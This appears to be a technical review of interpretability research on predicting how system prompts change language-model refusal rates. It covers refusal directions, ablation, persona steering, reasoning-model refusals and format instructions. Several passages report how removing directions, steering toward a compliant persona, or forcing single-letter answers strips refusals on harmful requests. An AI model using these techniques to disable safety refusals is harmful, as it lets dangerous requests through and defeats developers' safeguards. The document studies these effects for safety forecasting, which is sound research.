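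To explain the pattern, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into a few active features out of thousands. For each of the 11 kinds, they ranked the features by how much more often each was active on refused requests than on answered ones, and listed the top 1,000. Depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 features appeared on all 11 lists. They concluded that refusal has a shared core, plus features specific to a style or subject. But the overlap may overstate the core. Few features are active on any one request, so a list of 1,000 probably includes many that barely distinguish refused from answered requests.

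Ablation separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. With one safety direction removed, Gemma refused none of the test set's requests about hate speech or crime, but it still refused 34–45% of the requests in the four groups about missing capabilities or information. Those refusals must partly depend on something other than that direction.

### Several directions can still feed one decision

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimization instead of averaging. They looked for vectors that stop refusals of harmful requests when removed, cause refusals of harmless ones when added, and change little else. They then extended the search from single vectors to cones. With perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ as its edges, a cone contains every combination

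$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

apart from zero. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cones of up to five dimensions whose sampled directions affected refusal. The weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models.

Perpendicular directions aren't necessarily independent mechanisms. Removing one leaves the projection onto the other unchanged at that layer, but can change it at later layers, which compute their updates from what remains. Suppose an activation has a projection of 2 onto $v$ and 1 onto a perpendicular direction $r$, and the next layer adds half of the first projection to the second. The projection onto $r$ then rises to 2, but it stays at 1 if someone removes $v$ first. Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interference in real models.

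They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, which two directions meet if ablating either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that roughly met this condition and still affected refusal, though each new one had less effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together reduced refusals further. They took this as evidence that refusal involves several distinct mechanisms.

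A model with only one refusal variable could produce much the same evidence. In the earlier made-up model, the first number records how harmful a request seems, the second records how inclined the model is to refuse, and the model refuses if the second exceeds 1.5. A typical refused request is at $(4, 3)$. Ablating either of the perpendicular directions $(0.95, 0.32)$ and $(-0.32, 0.95)$ lowers the second number from 3 to 1.5, so the model answers. Ablating both lowers it to 0. Adding 5 units of either direction to a harmless request at $(0, 0)$ raises the second number above 1.5, so the model refuses. Every direction between these two also passes both the ablation and addition tests, even though refusal depends only on the second number.

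Directions that pass the same causal tests can also give opposite forecasts. System prompt C from the earlier example shifts activations by $(2, 0)$ and adds no refusals, while prompt D shifts them by $(0, 2)$ and adds some. C scores higher than D along the first direction (1.9 versus 0.6) but lower along the second (−0.6 versus 1.9).

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) introduces a method that estimates several directions in seconds on a laptop, compared with hours for the cone search. The method fits a nonlinear classifier to activations on matched harmful and harmless requests, then finds the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest.

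Removing one direction had a limited effect in the larger Qwen3 models. Qwen3 8B gave harmful answers to 20% of harmful requests after Winninger removed one direction and to 73% after he removed five. The figures for Qwen3 14B were 6% and 19%, so most of its refusals apparently depended on something his method did not capture or could not remove. Removing random directions had no such effect in these two models.

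When the directions were added, however, only the first clearly caused Qwen3 8B to refuse harmless requests. The second sometimes did, but it soon made the text incoherent, and the rest had little or no effect. Winninger says he can't tell whether this reflects an implementation mistake or the real structure of refusal. His classifier learned to separate harmful from harmless requests, so some of its directions may represent harm without controlling refusal.

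### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

A model can represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that activations mainly reflect harmfulness at the last token of the request and refusal at the last token of the template. The test used harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones it refused, and checked whether each request's activation was closer to the average for refused harmful requests or for answered harmless ones. In Llama-2, the refusal pattern appeared only in later layers.

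The template contributes to refusal. Leaving out the fixed tokens that follow the user's message lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 59% in Llama-3 8B, from 100% to 85% in Llama-2 7B, and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2 7B.

The causal test added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm, so that judging the request harmful and refusing it would lead to different words. The normal answer is "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction moved the models toward "Certainly", as if the request had become harmful, while steering along the refusal direction still tended to produce "No".

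Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal without fully reversing the harmfulness signal, which suggests that text can change one while leaving much of the other in place. A system prompt with an instruction to answer every question might have the same effect. The harmfulness signal at the end of the request might stay high while the refusal signal at the end of the template fell, and a forecast based on harmfulness would then predict refusals that don't occur. A prompt describing the users as trained chemists might instead lower the harmfulness signal, and refusals might fall as a result. The study did not compare system prompts, so these possibilities still need to be tested.

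One pass through the model produces the activations for both readings. The refusal reading is better for forecasting refusals. The harmfulness reading could help explain the forecast, and a request whose readings suggest it is harmful but unlikely to be refused is a good candidate for sampling. But steering along the harmfulness direction also made models refuse, so a prompt that raises the harmfulness reading will probably raise the later refusal reading in many cases.

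The researchers also found that harmfulness directions vary more between risk categories than refusal directions do. This fits the comparison of the 11 kinds of refusal, in which hate speech and crime were similar to each other and most of the low similarities involved missing capabilities or information.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge and for safety

Comparisons between kinds of refusal are hard to interpret when the requests also differ in wording and subject. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* addressed this with 213 matched sets of four requests. Each set has one request that the model should refuse because it can't know the answer, one that it should refuse for safety or privacy, and an answerable version of each. An example of the first kind is a request for a fictional person's phone number, and an example of the second is a request for a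 real person's private number.

The researchers tested three models and three versions further trained to give both kinds of refusal. They kept only sets on which all six models behaved as intended, so borderline cases are missing. For each kind of refusal, they subtracted the average activation on the answerable versions from the average on the refused ones. This gave two directions, whose cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most.

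They then split each direction into a component along the line midway between the two and a component specific to that kind. At length 1, the shared component had a length of 0.92–0.95 and the specific one 0.32–0.39. These figures restate the cosine similarity $s$ and are not separate evidence, since for any two directions of length 1,

$$\text{shared} = \sqrt{\frac{1+s}{2}}, \qquad \text{specific} = \sqrt{\frac{1-s}{2}}.$$

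Even perpendicular directions would have a "shared" component of 0.71. The cosine similarity is therefore the better number to compare across studies.

This figure is much higher than the 0.30 between general safety and unsupported tasks in the study of 11 kinds. Matching the requests probably removed differences unrelated to refusal, but choosing the layer with the best agreement also raised the figure. The two studies also define non-safety refusals differently. Some of the apparent variety among refusal directions may therefore come from the requests used to estimate them.

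The classifiers the researchers trained transferred better from safety refusals to knowledge refusals than the other way around. A classifier trained to separate safety refusals from their controls was 80–86% accurate on knowledge refusals. One trained on knowledge refusals was only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. This favors estimating the direction from safety refusals if a forecaster can use only one, though classifying requests is not the same as forecasting a prompt's effect.

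The researchers propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. The difference between the two kinds of refusal grew mainly in the last layers. In those layers, the shared direction favored words such as "sorry", while the difference separated "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy". If the proposal is right, a middle-layer projection could detect both kinds of refusal, and a late-layer projection could help tell them apart.

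### A system prompt that restricts one subject

Suppose a bank instructs its chatbot to decline questions about tax. Write an activation as $(g, t)$, where $g$ is the projection onto a general refusal direction estimated from harmful requests. The second number, $t$, is the position along a perpendicular direction that rises when the deployer's instructions rule out the subject. In this invented model both affect refusal:

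$$\text{logit}(p) = -3 + 1.5g + 1.5t$$

Without the system prompt, tax questions are at $(0.2, 0)$. The prompt moves them 3 units in a direction whose cosine similarity with the general direction is 0.1, a shift of about $(0.3, 2.98)$. The forecaster measures only $g$ and fitted the curve on system prompts that left $t$ at 0, so the forecast uses $-3 + 1.5g$.

| | $g$ | $t$ | Forecast refusal rate | Actual refusal rate |
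|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the prompt | 0.2 | 0 | 6% | 6% |
| With the prompt | 0.5 | 2.98 | 10% | 90% |

The forecast misses almost the whole effect, even though $g$ does affect refusal and the curve is correct for every prompt used to fit it. The size of the error depends on the angle. At a cosine similarity of 0.3, the forecast would be 21% and the actual rate 95%. At 0.9, they would be 79% and 96%.

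Even sampling could miss the change in an overall average. If 5% of the test requests are about tax, the overall refusal rate rises by about 4 percentage points, which 100 sampled answers would not reliably detect. If none are about tax, neither method could detect the change. The test set should therefore include requests about the restricted subject, with their results reported separately.

Nobody appears to have measured whether real subject restrictions move activations this way. The similarities among the 11 kinds of refusal come from different requests and may not predict the effects of system prompts well. But Ha and colleagues' personas changed empathy while hardly moving the projection, so behavior could realistically change a lot with little change in the projection onto a chosen direction.

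### Why control is easier than prediction

One might reply that the extra directions don't matter, since steering along any one of them can make a model refuse. For someone who wants to raise refusals across the board, that may be enough. Forecasting needs more, and a simple formula shows why. Suppose that moving an activation by $\delta$ changes the log-odds of refusal by $w \cdot \delta$, where $w$ records how sensitive refusal is to movement in each direction. Steering by an amount $\alpha$ along $\hat{r}$ changes the log-odds by

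$$\alpha\,(w \cdot \hat{r}).$$

In a steering experiment, the experimenter chooses both the direction and $\alpha$, and any direction with a positive component along $w$ can steer refusal if $\alpha$ is large enough. In a forecast, the system prompt determines $\delta$, and the forecaster must infer $w \cdot \delta$ from $\hat{r} \cdot \delta$. This is possible for every $\delta$ only if $\hat{r}$ points the same way as $w$. Otherwise, some prompts will change refusals without changing $\hat{r} \cdot \delta$, and others will do the reverse.

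In the tax example, $w = (1.5, 1.5)$. Steering along the general direction, $(1, 0)$, would raise refusals, but measuring activations along it would miss the prompt's effect. Measuring them along $(0.71, 0.71)$ would predict the effect exactly. So even if refusal involves several directions, one measurement could be enough if it combines them with the right weights. A real network isn't linear, and the best weights may change with the request or the prompt, but the formula shows why a direction's success at steering is weak evidence that it will forecast well.

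Reading several directions is a way to estimate those weights. The forecast becomes

$$\text{logit}(p) = a + b_1 m_1 + b_2 m_2 + \dots + b_k m_k,$$

with one projection $m$ and one slope $b$ for each direction. Estimating the directions is cheap. In the study of 11 kinds, the usual direction estimated from only 32 requests of each type had an average similarity of 0.96 to one estimated from almost 20,000. The expensive part is learning the slopes, which takes judged answers under system prompts that move activations in different ways. If every prompt in the fit leaves $t$ unchanged, no number of answers will reveal its slope.

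Suppose researchers fit a linear forecast to 63 independent system prompts, with normally distributed projections and errors. If the added directions carry no information, going from one direction to two raises the error variance on new prompts by less than 2%, and going from one to 11 raises it by 20%. The ten extra directions therefore have to remove more than a sixth of the variance that the first direction leaves unexplained to improve the forecast. Prompts from the same family aren't independent, which makes the real increase larger. If nine prompts in each of seven families all behaved alike, there would effectively be only seven data points, too few to estimate 11 slopes.

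Separate slopes are harder to estimate when the directions are similar. If activations varied equally in every direction, projections onto the hate speech and crime directions would have a correlation of 0.92. Estimating separate slopes for them would then take about six times as many system prompts as for two unrelated directions, and would improve the forecast only slightly. It would be more sensible to start with one direction for safety refusals and another for refusals due to missing capabilities or information, and perhaps a third for false refusals.

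No fixed set of directions will cover every restriction a deployer might write. A forecaster can check whether a new prompt moves activations unusually far outside the measured directions, compared with the prompts used in the fit. Much of that movement may reflect harmless changes in tone or vocabulary, so it can't show that refusals will change. But it can identify prompts for which the forecast has little support, and the forecaster should sample responses to those before relying on it.

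## When a prompt changes the answer after the direction is read

A forecast that measures all the right directions can still fail if it measures them too early. The procedure described earlier reads the projection at one layer, at the last token before the response. Later layers then process that activation, and the model writes many more tokens, each of which can influence the ones after it.

Write $u^{(k)}$ for the update that layer $k$ adds to the last token's activation. After the final layer $L$, the projection is

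$$\hat{r} \cdot x^{(L+1)} = \hat{r} \cdot x^{(l)} + \sum_{k=l}^{L} \hat{r} \cdot u^{(k)}.$$

A reading at layer $l$ captures only the first term. Later layers also use the rest of the activation, and their attention heads can still draw on the system prompt's tokens, so two prompts with equal projections at layer $l$ can lead to different answers. Leaving out the later updates is harmless if they follow from the first term in the same way under every system prompt.

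### A persona that blocks refusal in late layers

Zhong and Li found a causal example in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*. They estimated a "compliant persona" direction by comparing activations under system prompts that called for full, direct answers with activations under prompts that called for evasion. They then steered two models along this direction while the models answered 313 harmful requests under an ordinary system prompt. As a test, they also removed the component along the persona direction, or along a random one:

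| Condition | Refusals, Llama-3.1-8B | Refusals, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Steering toward the persona | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Steering, persona component removed at the same layer | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Steering, persona component removed at a later layer | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Steering, random component removed at that later layer | 1.6% | 32.3% |

The persona direction was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Zhong and Li conclude that the persona acts as a gate, meaning that the model still computes a refusal signal but late layers don't turn it into a refusal.

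The recovery to 96.8% is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing the component at the same layer mostly removes the vector the researchers had just added. The recovery to 85.9% is more informative, because the researchers removed the component after other layers had processed the steered activation and ran the random control at the same point.

A cosine of −0.18 also allows some direct cancellation, since a push 10 units long at that angle lowers the projection onto the refusal direction by 1.8 units. Zhong and Li report the angle but not the change in projection, so they can't rule out that cancellation contributed. Adding the refusal direction back at one late layer raised Llama's refusals to 42.8%, and adding it at two late layers raised them to 65.5%, while adding it early left them at 2.6%. They infer from this that the gate acts late, but the early result is hard to interpret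 because one classifier rated 98.1% of those answers unsafe, while another judge found almost no harmful information in them.

Only some of the lost refusals became harmful answers. In Llama, automated judges flagged 42.2% of the steered answers as harmful. Another 56.2% were neither refusals nor flagged, and Zhong and Li describe such answers as typically incoherent or off-topic. The same steering left all the answers to 50 harmless questions coherent, so it hadn't made the model incoherent in general.

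Steering the persona at one layer cannot change the prompt's activations in earlier layers. Any projection read before that layer would have stayed the same while refusals fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, so a forecast based on it alone would have missed the drop.

A system prompt that assigns a role works differently because the model processes it from the first layer onward, so its effect may already be visible in an earlier projection. Zhong and Li imposed the persona by steering, at a strength they chose, and didn't measure how far a written role moves activations along the persona direction. The system prompts used to find that direction were also about how freely to answer, so a role such as "travel agent" might barely move activations along it, while "a consultant who never holds back" might move them a lot. The study tested only two models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so its result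 is a reason to test role prompts separately but isn't evidence that they usually weaken refusal.

Measuring how far a role takes the model from its default assistant character would probably not be enough to predict a system prompt's effect. The persona direction was nearly perpendicular to the direction that separates this default character from role-play (cosine 0.10 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen).

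A gate also calls for a different forecasting formula. The earlier formulas gave each direction its own slope and added the results. Suppose instead that $q$ measures the persona on a scale from 0 to 1, and that it weakens the effect of the refusal projection $m$:

$$\text{logit}(p) = -3 + 2m(1 - q)$$

In this invented example, raising $q$ from 0 to 0.9 lowers the refusal probability from 95% to 8% for a harmful request at $m = 3$, and from 12% to 5% for a harmless one at $m = 0.5$. The log-odds fall by 5.4 for the harmful request and 0.9 for the harmless one, so no single slope for the persona can fit both. A forecaster would need a term that multiplies the two projections, and enough role prompts in the fitting set to estimate it.

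### Why not read the last layer?

Reading a later layer misses less of the model's computation. *SafeSwitch* (2025) trained classifiers to predict, before a model began its answer, whether that answer would be unsafe. Classifiers on the last few layers had F1 scores above 85%. F1 combines the share of unsafe answers that a classifier flags with the share of flagged answers that are actually unsafe. Letting the model write a few tokens first improved the predictions.

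Late layers also come closer to representing particular words. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) checked, for 17 refusals, at which layer the model's next word became its top prediction. "Sorry" was the top prediction in none of them at layer 18, in 14 at layer 22, and in all 17 at layer 23. The paper cautions that this does not show where the model decides to refuse. A system prompt that asks for refusals without apologies might therefore lower the projection at a late layer, even if the model refuses just as often.

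The first-token refusal score includes the effect of every layer, so it should catch a persona that acts in late layers, at least in a chat model whose refusals begin predictably. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026), a study of answer formats, found that when Llama-3.1-8B responded to open-ended questions, 99.5% of its refusals began with "I", compared with 1.7% of its other answers. The score is much less useful when the first token begins a chain of reasoning or has to follow a fixed format.

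### Refusals that form during the reasoning

In a reasoning model, the last token of the template comes before the reasoning, and the answer may begin hundreds of tokens later. In *First Token Matters* (2026), late layers favored openings such as "Okay" and "Alright" whether or not the model went on to give a harmful answer, so a score based on that first token would be a poor measure of refusal.

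How much the reasoning matters was the subject of an experiment by Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*. They took 2,446 harmful or borderline requests, had each model reason about every request five times, and generated five answers from each piece of reasoning. A judge scored the answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. The table gives the average standard deviation of these scores:

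| Model | Across all answers to a request | Across answers after the same reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of this drop comes from sample size, since a standard deviation from five answers tends to be smaller than one from 25, especially when one outcome is rare. The individual cases are more convincing. For one request to the DeepSeek Llama model, ten answers were generated for each piece of reasoning. With some pieces all ten were refusals, and with others all ten complied fully.

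Despite this variation, a forecast made before the reasoning may still predict the refusal rate, because the rate is an average over many runs and doesn't require predicting the outcome of each one. The forecast fails if a system prompt changes how often the reasoning leads to refusal without changing the earlier projection.

That seems plausible, because small changes in the reasoning can greatly change the outcome. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected requests where the outcome depended strongly on the reasoning, then regenerated the rest of the text from successive points in the reasoning. In the DeepSeek Llama model, the first sentence often settled the outcome. Two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 continuations each. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually.

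GPT-OSS-20B's developers trained it to recall and reason about safety policies before answering. A deployer's rule might likewise have little effect until the model considers it in its reasoning. A projection at the end of the prompt could then miss much of the rule's effect. None of these experiments compared system prompts, so this is a conjecture.

### Directions before and after the reasoning

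Yamaguchi and colleagues estimated one refusal direction from the tokens at the end of the prompt and another from the reasoning tokens. They computed each as the difference in mean activations between refused and answered cases. The two directions generally had low cosine similarity, and the best layer for the reasoning direction was four to eight layers later than for the prompt direction. Ablating either direction lowered refusals in all four models. But ablating the reasoning direction also typically reduced scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5–30%, so it affected more than refusal.

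The low similarity is another reason to estimate a direction at the same point in the text where one measures the projection.

*Beyond a Single Direction* compared the causal effects of reading points in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The researchers took 100 harmful requests that the model normally refuses and steered it away from refusal:

| Reasoning | Direction used for steering | Requests answered |
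|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning, kept fixed | From before the reasoning | 39% |
| Original reasoning, kept fixed | From after the reasoning | 43% |
| No reasoning | From before the reasoning | 70% |
| New reasoning, written under steering | From before the reasoning | 94% |
| New reasoning, written under steering | None while answering | 48% |

The difference between 39% and 43% is only four requests, too few to favor either reading point. The larger differences suggest that steering works partly through the reasoning it produces. When the model wrote new reasoning under steering, that text alone led it to answer 48% of the requests. The original reasoning seems to have partly reduced the effect of steering.

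The 70% figure is harder to interpret. The model refused all 100 requests when it could reason normally, but the main results include no run that removed the reasoning without also steering the model, so some of the 70% may come from removing the reasoning. The study also covers only one model and did not test whether particular statements in the reasoning caused the refusals.

Reasoning can also move a model away from refusal. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) applied a linear classifier for refusal along the whole chain of reasoning. In models with weak safety training, the scores were high for much of the chain, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. In well-aligned models, they dropped little or not at all. The drop was larger in deeper layers, and cutting the reasoning short reduced it and led to more refusals.

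A forecast made halfway through a weakly aligned model's reasoning would therefore predict refusals that don't happen. Yin and colleagues interpret the high scores as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. But they trained the classifier on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to general chat, so the scores may partly measure whether the request is harmful. The drop in the score does appear to contribute to harmful answers, because when they disabled about 3% of the attention heads, chosen because they lowered the score, the share of harmful answers fell below 10%.

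### Where to take the forecast in a reasoning model

Activations measured while a model is reasoning can help predict its final answer. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) trained linear classifiers on these activations to predict whether the final answer to a harmful request would be safe. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the F1 score for safe answers was between 56 and 74, compared with 23 to 33 for guessing at the base rate. After 20 sentences of reasoning, a classifier could predict the answer as many as 50 sentences before it appeared.

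These classifiers had higher F1 scores than methods based on the text of the reasoning, including GPT-4.1 and human readers. Their advantage was less consistent on the area under the precision-recall curve, where a text classifier that checked the reasoning paragraph by paragraph did slightly better for the two DeepSeek models. So the text alone may sometimes be enough for a deployer who can't record activations.

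Reading later brings back the random error that a projection was supposed to avoid. A model that samples its words will reason differently each time, so a forecaster has to average over several attempts. Suppose that a model refuses a request half the time, and that half of its reasoning leads to refusal with 90% probability and the other half with 10%. The variance of a single answer is

$$0.25 = 0.16 + 0.09,$$

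where 0.16 comes from differences between pieces of reasoning and 0.09 from chance after the reasoning ends. A perfect reading at the end of the reasoning removes only the 0.09. It would take 64 pieces of reasoning to match the precision of 100 complete answers. With 800 tokens of reasoning and 200 of answer, that is 51,200 tokens instead of 100,000, plus the saving on judging. If the reasoning fully determines the outcome, as it nearly does in GPT-OSS-20B, the reading doesn't reduce the number of attempts at all.

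A reading taken before the model reasons is a sensible first step for comparing many system prompts, because it needs no generated text. The curve must still be based on answers the model gave after reasoning. If the predictions are consistently too high or too low for a family of prompts, the reasoning is probably changing the outcome in a way the projection doesn't capture, and those prompts need a later reading or full answers.

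### Instructions about the form of the answer

System prompts often specify a format, such as a category label or a table, and these instructions can affect refusal even though they don't mention safety. Epifantsev and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B multiple-choice and open-ended versions of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The models refused some of the open-ended questions but almost never refused the multiple-choice versions.

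The instruction that specified the answer's form caused much of the difference. On multiple-choice versions of questions that Llama usually refused when they were open-ended, adding this instruction lowered the probability that Llama would open with a refusal from about 50% to about 5%. Putting the instruction in the system prompt rather than the user's message made no clear difference. A sentence that only described the task had a much smaller effect.

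Some of this drop is unavoidable, since a model that can write only one symbol has no room to explain a refusal. A single symbol also reveals less than a full explanation. The drop therefore doesn't imply an equal increase in harm.

In Llama, the projection did fall. Epifantsev and colleagues estimated a refused-minus-answered direction on separate requests and measured its cosine similarity with activations about a third of the way through the network:

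| Requests given to Llama-3.1-8B | Cosine with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmful reference requests | about 0.34 |
| Hazardous questions, open-ended, usually refused | 0.11–0.12 |
| The same questions as multiple choice | 0.035–0.038 |
| Harmless requests | about 0.03 |

A forecast for Llama would probably have predicted fewer refusals, and for the right reason. In Qwen3-8B, the difference had the same sign but was much weaker. Both averages were close to zero, and the two groups contained only 40 and 27 refused questions. Yet adding the format instruction affected Qwen's answers the same way as Llama's. The same forecast could therefore work for Llama and fail for Qwen.

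Even the Llama result doesn't isolate the effect of the format instruction. The multiple-choice version added answer options and changed the system prompt as well. When the researchers tested the instruction on its own, they measured word probabilities and not the projection.

Some of the effect also seems to arise after the direction is read. In Llama, the attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters were in roughly the last quarter of the network. Disabling ten of them raised the probability of a refusal opening from under 1% to about 5%, while disabling random heads in the same layers changed little. The probability was 50% without the format instruction, so those heads explain only part of the change. In Qwen, disabling the corresponding heads did not bring refusals back.

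### What would catch each failure, and at what cost

The table below combines these results with some inference, since nobody has yet tested the remedies on forecasts for new system prompts.

| Cause of the error | Later reading point | Second direction | Short generated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona acts in late layers | Probably, near the last layer | Yes, if the fit includes roles and a product term | Yes |
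| Reasoning changes the outcome | Yes, near the end of the reasoning; less reliable halfway | Only if the effect is already visible before the reasoning | No, because the reasoning has to finish first |
| Required format | Perhaps, in models like Qwen3-8B | Perhaps, with a direction for the format | Yes, often within a few tokens |

Reading a later layer takes almost no extra compute, because the same pass computes it. Researchers only have to estimate another direction and fit another curve, and they can reuse the answers they have already judged. Reading a later token takes more compute, because the model first has to generate the tokens leading up to it.

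A second direction also adds little work to each forecast, but it takes work to set up. Zhong and Li kept about 200 judged answers for each side of their persona comparison, and the fit also requires judged answers under role prompts. That work is worthwhile for a platform with thousands of characters, but probably not for a company with three prompts.

Generating a short answer adds computation to every request, but only a modest amount in models that don't reason first. A 20-token answer takes a fifteenth as much generation as a 300-token one. Short answers can show that refusals have disappeared, but not always whether the answers that replace them are harmful or incoherent, as Zhong and Li's results illustrate. Relying on short answers also misclassifies responses that open with a refusal and then comply.

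If a forecast predicts that a model will refuse 97% of harmful requests and the true rate is 2%, ten short answers will almost certainly expose the error. Smaller errors take many more answers to detect. When the refusal rate is near 50%, a deployer needs about 200 independent answers to have an 80% chance of detecting an error of 10 percentage points. By then, the deployer has measured the rate to within a few points and gains little from the forecast.
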